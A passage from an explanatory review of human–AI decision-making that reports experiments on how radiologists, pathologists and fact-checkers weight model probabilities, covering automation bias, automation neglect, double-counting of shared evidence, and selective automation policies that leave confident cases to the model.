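Kiani and colleagues raise the possibility of *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, defines this as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. Researchers first described it in aviation. According to the review, the clearest experimental estimate in medicine comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious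 a breast image is. The radiologists believed a new AI product had made the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

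These drops look larger than the one in the liver study, but they measure something slightly different. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the table compares right advice with wrong advice. We don't know how the radiologists would have done without advice, so we can't apply the break-even formula. The suggestions also came without probabilities, so the radiologists had only the image and a run of 10 correct answers to judge them by.

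Some of this effect may have little to do with automation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some was labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors significantly less accurate under either label. A hospital that replaced the model with a colleague's second opinion might therefore see similar harm when that opinion was wrong.

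Wrong output can also affect what doctors do without affecting the diagnosis they record. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists in a simulation gave both a BI-RADS category and a recommendation for the patient's care. Wrong AI estimates significantly lowered the accuracy of their recommendations but not of their categories, so a study that scored only the diagnostic category would have missed most of the harm. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, the trainees still changed their recommendation to follow the wrong estimate.

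*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, which examined cancers that pathologists missed because of an AI, concludes that young pathologists are the most vulnerable and that showing measures of confidence could help. It might, but the pathologists in the liver study saw a probability for every patch, and wrong predictions still misled them, including the specialists. Showing a probability protects people only if it tends to be lower when the model is wrong and people give it the right weight. Few of the medical studies test either condition.

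### Radiologists compared with an ideal user

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested the second condition directly. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for hospitals, to examine chest X-rays of past Stanford patients. For each possible finding, such as an opacity in the lungs, the radiologists gave a probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

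The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw a model's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The model was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and did not receive the clinical history. Before they began, the radiologists learned how well the model had done in earlier tests and looked at 50 examples of its output.

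The radiologists worked under one of three designs:

- 159 radiologists saw 60 patients once each, 15 under each combination of information.
- 33 radiologists saw 60 patients under all four combinations, in four sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists judged 50 patients without the model and then again with it.

In the second and third designs, the researchers could compare the same radiologist's judgements of the same patient with and without the model. The designs gave similar results, so neither memory of a patient nor reluctance to change a recent answer seems to explain the findings.

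Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers counted a condition as present if the average probability from five experienced chest radiologists was above 50%. Accuracy in this study means agreement with that panel, which can be wrong. The main results held under several other ways of deciding whether a condition was present.

By this standard, the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities brought the radiologists' own about 18% closer to the model's, but on average no closer to the panel. The radiologists also took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average distance from the panel by 4%.

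The average again combined opposite effects. The model improved radiologists' judgements when it gave a condition a probability close to zero, but made them worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. It also improved the judgements of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that a condition was absent.

This harm is stronger evidence of misuse than the harm from wrong predictions in the liver study. Even an ideal user does worse on the cases where the model is wrong, because nobody can pick those cases out in advance. But a radiologist can see when a probability is in the middle of the range, so an ideal user would discount it there if it weren't useful, and would do at least as well on average as without it. The radiologists must therefore have been using the model's probabilities wrongly.

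### Too little weight, and the same evidence counted twice

Agarwal and colleagues describe the errors with an extended version of the combination formula:

final odds = (radiologist's own odds)^*d* × (model's likelihood ratio)^*b*

An ideal user has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that includes only the information the model adds to what they already know. The researchers used the panel's verdicts and the probabilities that the radiologists gave without the model to estimate how an ideal user would have judged each case. They then looked for the version of the formula that best fitted what the radiologists did.

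In that version, *d* was 0.88 and *b* was 0.26, so the radiologists gave the model far less weight than their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*. The radiologists also behaved as though the model's evidence were independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray. This error is called *signal dependence neglect*.

The bearing inspector started at 30%, saw a model's prediction of 70% and worked with a base rate of 20%. With the radiologists' weights, the inspector would end up at about 46%. The best answer was 80%, 70% or 30%, depending on how much the inspector's information overlapped with the model's, so the same weights can move the inspector's estimate far too little or too much.

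Automation neglect alone can't explain why the model's output did harm, because giving good evidence too little weight is still better than ignoring it. Counting the same evidence twice, however, can move a person's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of X-rays show an opacity in the lungs, and a radiologist who has noticed a faint shadow puts the probability at 32%. The model's probability is 30%, and it already reflects the shadow and everything else the radiologist saw, so the radiologist should come down to 30%. But 30% is above the base rate, so a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence will count it in favour of an opacity. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would instead go up to about 37%.

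Agarwal and colleagues estimate from the radiologists' recommendations that the typical radiologist considers a false alarm half as bad as a miss, which implies a probability threshold of one third for recommending follow-up. At that threshold, seeing the model's output would lead the radiologist in the example to switch from correctly not recommending follow-up to wrongly recommending it.

The researchers grouped the cases by comparing the ideal change with the change that would result from treating the model's evidence as independent. Negative numbers in the last two columns mean that judgements came closer to the panel's.

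| Change implied by treating the evidence as independent | Share of cases | Effect of the model on radiologists | Estimated effect on an ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than ideal | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, but larger than ideal | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The three effects on radiologists, weighted by their shares, add up to about +0.002, or almost zero. An ideal user would have gained in every row.

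*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches the same conclusion through mathematics alone. Under some conditions, people who misjudge how much a model's evidence overlaps with their own make worse decisions with an informative output than without it.

The estimated weights are less certain than the finding that the model's output sometimes did harm. The weights depend on whether the probabilities radiologists gave on their own capture everything the radiologists had noticed, and Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis. They first circulated the work in 2023 in a working-paper series without peer review. Still, *b* was well below *d* in all three versions of the formula they compared, and it never exceeded 0.53.

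Other data also point to automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compares the radiologists with participants in a separate experiment, where an AI gave its recommendation in words instead of as a probability. Both groups gave the AI too little weight, so people's difficulty with probabilities can't be the only cause.

The radiologists also differed a great deal. About 48% did better with the model, but neither their experience nor their accuracy alone reliably predicted who would. Dratsch and colleagues found that experience gave some protection against wrong suggestions, but a radiologist who resists those may also resist correct ones. Neither study justifies assuming that senior radiologists will benefit from a probability and junior ones won't.

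### How over-reliance and underweighting can both be true

The experiments on wrong advice seem to show that doctors trust models too much, while Agarwal and colleagues conclude that doctors give models too little weight. Part of the conflict comes from how the wrong-advice experiments sort their cases. In an invented example with two possible diagnoses, a doctor is right on 60 of 100 cases and a model on 80. Their mistakes are independent, and nothing on the screen or in the image shows which cases the model got wrong.

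| | Right where the model is right (80) | Right where the model is wrong (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Doctor who follows the model in half of disagreements | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| Ideal user, who always follows it | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The doctor in the second row follows the model too seldom, and would get 10 more cases right by always following it. But an experiment on wrong advice would appear to show severe automation bias, because this doctor's accuracy on the model's mistakes fell from 60% to 30%. The ideal user does worst of all on those cases. A drop in accuracy on the model's mistakes shows that the model influenced people, as any useful model will. It is evidence of over-reliance only if people ignored a reason to doubt the model, such as a low probability or a clear sign in the image.

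The same person can also make both errors, on different cases. The radiologists gave the model too little weight when it had detected something they had missed, and too much when it repeated what they already knew. Telling them to trust it more would reduce the first error but worsen the second. They would do better with information about how much the model's information overlaps with their own, perhaps from records of past cases like those suggested for the bearing inspectors.

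The liver model was less accurate than most of the pathologists, so they had good reason to keep many of their own answers, whereas the chest X-ray model was better than most of the radiologists. A rate of switching to the model's answer that is too high for the pathologists could therefore be too low for the radiologists.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) quotes Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on both studies, as saying "we're stuck between distrust and dependence". He and the physician Eric Topol argue for separating the roles of AI and radiologists more clearly.

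Agarwal and colleagues calculated how such a separation might work for lung opacities. They assumed that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient, and used the model's probability to choose the best arrangement for each X-ray. If a missed opacity costs less than about $100, the model should decide nearly every case alone. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should read about half of the X-rays, but in most of those they should not see the model's probability. If ideal users replaced the real radiologists, far more of the cases would go to a person who could see the probability.

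## Deciding which cases to leave to the model: fact-checking and fake news

The plan to divide X-rays between a model and radiologists was only a calculation, but two of the economists behind it, Nikhil Agarwal and Alex Moehring, later tested a similar division on people who judged whether statements were true. For each statement, an organisation can let the model decide alone, a person decide alone, or a person decide after seeing the model's probability. In *selective automation*, the model decides the cases where its confidence is high, and people decide the rest.

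Suppose a news website has to label 100 claims as true or false. The figures in this example are invented.

| Model's confidence | Claims | Correct if the model decides | Correct if a person decides alone | Correct if a person sees the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.95 | 40 | 38 | 30 | 34 |
| about 0.80 | 30 | 24 | 21 | 23 |
| about 0.60 | 30 | 18 | 20 | 21 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 71 | 78 |

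A person working alone spends one minute on each claim. When they can see the model's probability, they spend 0.5 minutes on each claim in the top band, 0.8 minutes in the middle band and one minute in the bottom band.

| Policy | Correct labels | Minutes of human work |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides everything | 80 | 0 |
| A person decides everything alone | 71 | 100 |
| A person decides everything with the probability | 78 | 74 |
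| The model decides the top two bands, a person decides the rest alone | 82 | 30 |
| The model decides the top two bands, a person decides the rest with the probability | 83 | 30 |

The probability helps the person in every band, but in the top two they would do better to copy the model. The model has the higher total (80, against 78 for the person with the probability), but leaving every case to it would lose three correct labels in the bottom band. Whether those three are worth 30 minutes of work depends on how much a wrong label harms the website.

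The example assumes that people handle the 30 hard claims equally well whether or not they also see the easy ones. But changing which claims people receive may affect how hard they work and what they believe about those claims.

### Predicting how a policy will perform

A designer can put the boundary between model and person anywhere, and can reveal or hide any part of the probability, so nobody could test every policy. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a method that requires only one measured curve, which economists call a *sufficient statistic*. The curve, V(*x*), is the share of statements people classify correctly when the screen gives a probability *x* that the statement is true. The method has four steps:

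1. Calibrate the model's probabilities on statements with known answers.
2. Show people these probabilities and measure their accuracy at each one, which gives V(*x*).
3. Compare V(*x*) with the accuracy of simply following the model, which is *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Where people do worse than that, let the model decide.
4. For the remaining statements, use the curve to predict what would happen if the screen showed less. A message that covers several probabilities counts as their average, so if people learn only that a group of statements averages 0.57, their predicted accuracy is V(0.57).

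The shape of the curve determines how much information about the model's probability to show people. In the experiment described below, people were right on about 73% of statements when the screen showed 0.24 and 79% when it showed 0.81, which averages to 76% for equal numbers of each. If the screen showed the average probability, 0.525, for every statement, the curve predicts that people would be right on only about 63%. Showing the exact probability is best whenever the curve bends upwards like this. If people stopped checking as soon as the model seemed fairly sure, the curve could bend the other way, and hiding some of the information would help.

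The method assumes that only the probability implied by a message affects accuracy. If so, people should do equally well when the screen shows 0.70 and when it says the model's probability is equally likely to be 0.50 or 0.90. This assumption would probably fail if the person and the model relied on the same evidence, as the radiologists and their model did. The overlap was small in the fact-checking task, where people's own probabilities were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.13 among true statements and 0.20 among false ones).

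### Testing five policies on statements from Wikipedia

Agarwal and colleagues used 41,969 statements based on Wikipedia, of which 65.4% were true. They asked GPT-4o, a leading language model in 2024, whether each statement was true or false, without giving it internet access. They then calibrated the probabilities it gave to the words "true" and "false".

In July 2024, 1,501 American adults judged 30 statements each. The screen showed the statement, the AI's probability that it was true, and a link to a Google search. Participants gave their own probability on a slider, where anything above 50% counted as "true", and then learned the answer. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification and could win $20 in a lottery that rewarded accurate probabilities.

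They were right on 73.5% of statements, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. When the AI's probability was 0.50, which favored neither answer, they were right 62% of the time. But when it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than the AI.

The researchers used these results to choose five policies. They preregistered the choice in an amendment to their analysis plan (2024) and tested the policies that September on 2,000 new participants. Each participant judged eight statements under each policy, in random order. The time in the table is an average over all statements, including those the AI decided.

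| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide after seeing the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide after seeing 24%, 57% or 81%, whichever fits best | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| The AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
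| The AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The last policy did best, beating showing people the probability for every statement by 2.6 percentage points and letting the AI decide everything by 1.6 points (*p* < 0.001 for both differences). It also took less than half as much human time as having people decide everything. Compared with the AI alone, though, each additional correct answer took about 21 minutes of human work.

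Most of the benefit came from choosing whether the model or a person judged each statement. On the uncertain statements, showing people the model's probability improved overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.44). People can learn little from a probability near 0.50.

If people must make every decision, the probability is more useful. Showing it raised accuracy by about 3.5 points compared with no AI, and three coarse levels worked as well as the exact number. The loan specialists did better with a category, but they had nothing useful to add to the AI's probability, so the best display was the one that made them follow it. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a two-way signal would also be best in fact-checking if the goal were agreement with the AI rather than accuracy.

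All the predictions were within 1.6 points of the actual results. The largest error was for people without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because statements the AI is confident about are also slightly easier for people.

### Less effort, and too much faith in their own evidence

People made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when its probability was 1 than when it was 0.50. Some of that difference could be because those statements were easier, so the comparison with people who saw no probability is more informative. Showing the probability cut the time by 7 seconds on statements with a probability above 0.75, but by only 1 second on those between 0.25 and 0.75.

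This did little damage. The researchers estimated the accuracy of people's own evidence, apart from the AI's probability, and found a clear drop only on statements the AI rated below 0.25, where accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

A larger problem was that participants trusted their own findings too much. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. Suppose half of all statements are true, a participant's own search justifies a probability of 30%, and the AI independently gives 75%. Multiplying the odds gives a probability of 56%, so "true" is the better answer. According to the weights that best fitted the data, participants raised the AI's odds to the power 0.8, close to the ideal of 1, but their own to the power 1.6. With those weights the probability is 38%, so the participant answers "false".

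The radiologists, by contrast, gave too little weight to the AI but did not give too much to their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice. In an analysis they did not preregister, they estimate that correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would add only 0.1.

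In an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, Moehring suggested training AI to focus on information people aren't already using. Such a model might score lower on its own, but its probability would be more useful to the person reading it.

### Advice that was only a verdict

In many other experiments on fake news, participants saw a verdict without a probability, so these experiments can't show how people use a model's confidence. In *Humans and Algorithms Detecting Fake News* (2022), 110 people, mostly Dutch students, judged about 15 news articles each, rated their own confidence, and could then ask for an algorithm's advice, which was either "FAKE" or "REAL". They knew that the algorithm made mistakes but not how often.

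Participants asked for advice on 81% of the articles. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 66%, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.16). The algorithm was right on 67%. Participants usually kept their own answer when the algorithm's advice contradicted it.

Participants were less likely to accept advice on an article when they felt surer about it than about the other articles. But people who were more confident in general accepted advice about as often as everyone else. A system that sends cases to people according to confidence should therefore measure their confidence in each case rather than sort them by how confident they are in general.

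The published percentages also show that participants could barely tell the algorithm's good advice from its bad advice. When the algorithm contradicted them, it was right on 57% of the articles where they followed it and 53% of those where they didn't. The paper suggests that confidence estimates from the algorithm might help, but the experiment did not test this.

Explanations didn't clearly increase reliance either. In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020), people who received explanations did not agree with the AI significantly more often than people who received only its predictions. They lost trust in one version of the AI when its explanations showed that it judged articles by keywords. That may have been a sensible reaction, and measuring only how often people agreed with the AI would not detect it.

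### Telling people how good the detector is

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested how people respond to learning an AI's overall accuracy. The 545 participants read transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw the AI's guesses and chose whether to switch to them.

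The researchers selected the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five. Half the participants learned this number before choosing.

| AI's accuracy | Accuracy hidden | Accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | people did worse than on their own | no such drop |
| 40% | no significant change | no improvement |
| 60% | people improved | people improved |

Participants relied on the two weaker AIs less when they knew the accuracy, but relied on the strongest one about equally whether or not they knew it. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this to participants having expected a fairly good AI, so that knowing the accuracy changed their behaviour only when the AI was worse than they expected.

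The figure was the AI's overall accuracy on the five transcripts, not a probability for each guess. It was still more precise than a real disclosure could be, because it was the AI's score on the same cases the participants saw, whereas a developer can give only the score from past tests.

Participants could also only keep their own guess or take the AI's, which limited how they could use the information. If an AI is right 20% of the time, each of the other two contestants is the right answer 40% of the time on average. A participant who had picked the same contestant as this AI would usually have done better to switch to one of the other two, but the design didn't allow it.

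The same paper describes two related experiments. Von Schenk and colleagues (2024) offered people a lie detector that was 67% accurate, without telling them its accuracy. Only a minority used it, but those who did nearly always followed it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2024) had an algorithm flag game-show contestants who were likely to cheat their partner, and found the flags more useful when people saw them before watching the video than after.

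Expectations also seem to explain how people use AI to detect text written by AI. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked 87 Japanese students to estimate what percentage of each news article a human had written. The students could revise their estimates after seeing one from GPT-4 or another student. On average, they moved 59% of the way to GPT-4's estimate but only 33% of the way to the other student's, although the two were almost equally accurate. They apparently saw no accuracy figures for either source.

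In a 2025 repeat, the figure for ChatGPT was 51%, slightly below the 55% for linguists. Fu and Hanaki think beliefs about AI detection may have changed over time.

In these estimates, 50 means that a human wrote half the article, not that there is a 50% chance a human wrote all of it. GPT-4 may have given probabilities instead, because the prompt asked for its "belief" in the article's authenticity.

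Groh and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Fu and Hanaki, report that people who see an AI's prediction can also spot deepfake videos better than either the AI or people alone. This is more likely when people and models notice different clues, and other research cited by Fu and Hanaki suggests that they do when judging whether a video or recording is authentic.

### How much a newer model leaves for people

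The case for selective automation gets stronger as models improve, but leaving some cases to people may then add little. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculations in 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer language model, on 5,000 of the statements. They kept the human curve from 2024 and replaced only the AI's probabilities.

| | GPT-4o, as in the experiment | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
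| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything with the probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best selective policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, people deciding every statement would be more than 3 points less accurate than the AI alone. The best policy still sends about one statement in seven to people, but this raises accuracy by less than half a point because people are only slightly better than the AI on most of those statements.

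There were no new participants, so these are predictions. They assume that people would treat a probability of 0.90 from the newer model as they treated 0.90 from GPT-4o. If people trusted the newer model more, they might follow its confident answers more often, and the loss from letting them decide would shrink.

### Confident mistakes

The cases counted as confident in this experiment covered a wide range of probabilities. When the AI decided these cases and people judged the rest without seeing its probability, the statements it labelled true had an average probability of 0.81, and those it labelled false had an average of 0.24. About 19% of the first group and 24% of the second would therefore get the wrong label. Automation still improved accuracy because the participants would have done worse. Without the AI they were right on 68.9% of statements, compared with the 65.4% they would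 have got by calling every statement true. An organisation with professional fact-checkers should measure their accuracy and probably leave fewer cases to the model.

Counting correct answers also treats the two mistakes as equally serious. If labelling a true claim false does four times as much harm as letting a false one pass, the threshold formula gives 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80. The website should label a claim false only if the probability that it is false exceeds 0.80, even though a lower threshold would produce more correct labels.

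Even when people check the confident cases too, they often miss the model's mistakes. In *MAD-Sherlock* (2024), participants judged whether images matched their captions, then reconsidered after seeing the output of a system that was right 80% of the time. When the output gave arguments that a genuine pair was misinformation, half the participants switched to the wrong answer. In the city-photograph experiment by Li and colleagues, reported in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people accepted about 41% of the wrong advice from an overconfident AI, compared with 28% from a well-calibrated one.

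However, a model's high confidence is not enough reason to leave a case to it. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that no fixed rule for combining several agents' probabilities into one answer is reliable in all situations, unless it in effect always relies on the same agent. The paper suggests that collaboration could succeed if one agent settled only the obvious cases, but high confidence does not make a case obvious in the required sense. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 0.95 to each of 100 claims about local politics, and five are false. If a local reporter would recognise all five, leaving the claims to the model would add five mistakes. The website needs to know the reporter's accuracy on such claims, as well as the model's confidence, to tell whether automating them would add mistakes.

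### Disputed labels and changing news

All these accuracy figures depend on labels assigned by people. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 of their statements, disagreed with three labels, and found too little information to judge three others. They also examined 20 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol's answer differed from the label, and in 12 the label was wrong or ambiguous. The newer model's real accuracy may therefore be higher than 86.4%, and the predicted gain from adding people is much smaller than the uncertainty in the labels.

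Wrong labels also affect calibration. If a model is calibrated on such data, a probability of 0.95 means that 95% of similar statements are labelled "true", even though some of those labels are wrong. The gap between label and truth would probably be wider for political claims, where informed people disagree about what counts as misleading. The experiment used politically neutral statements, so its boundaries between cases left to the model and cases sent to a person may not apply during an election.

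News is also difficult because the right answer can change after a model is trained. If a minister resigned this morning, a model trained last year may confidently reject a true report of the resignation. The researchers removed most statements whose truth changes over time, such as those giving someone's age, so the experiment didn't test this. Web search raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from about 80% to 86%, though the search may sometimes have found the database containing the answers. In the first hours of a story, a search may find only copies of the same rumour. Recalibration can correct for gradual change, but it requires claims that have already been checked, and these arrive too late for breaking news. A website could send recent claims to people however confident the model is.

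### Who answers for the verdict

Someone whose article is mislabeled may want a person to explain the decision and correct it. Fu and Hanaki cite cases in which software wrongly identified students' work as AI-written, leading to misconduct proceedings and delayed graduations. Requiring a person to approve every verdict would give people someone to complain to, but that person may just repeat the model's mistake. A website could instead automate the high-confidence cases, give people a right of appeal, and have staff check a random sample of the automated verdicts. These checks would also show whether the model was still calibrated.

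Fact-checkers may not accept leaving some claims to a model. Liu, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centered NLP Fact-checking*, report that fact-checking organisations have adopted few automated tools because these fit poorly with their practices, values and needs. In *Co-FactChecker* (2026), an expert checks a claim with a language model by directly editing the model's written reasoning. The system did better than existing automatic and collaborative methods in automated tests, and human evaluators preferred it to correcting the model through conversation. An expert who works this way can explain how they reached a verdict, but has to spend time on every claim, including those the model would have got right alone.
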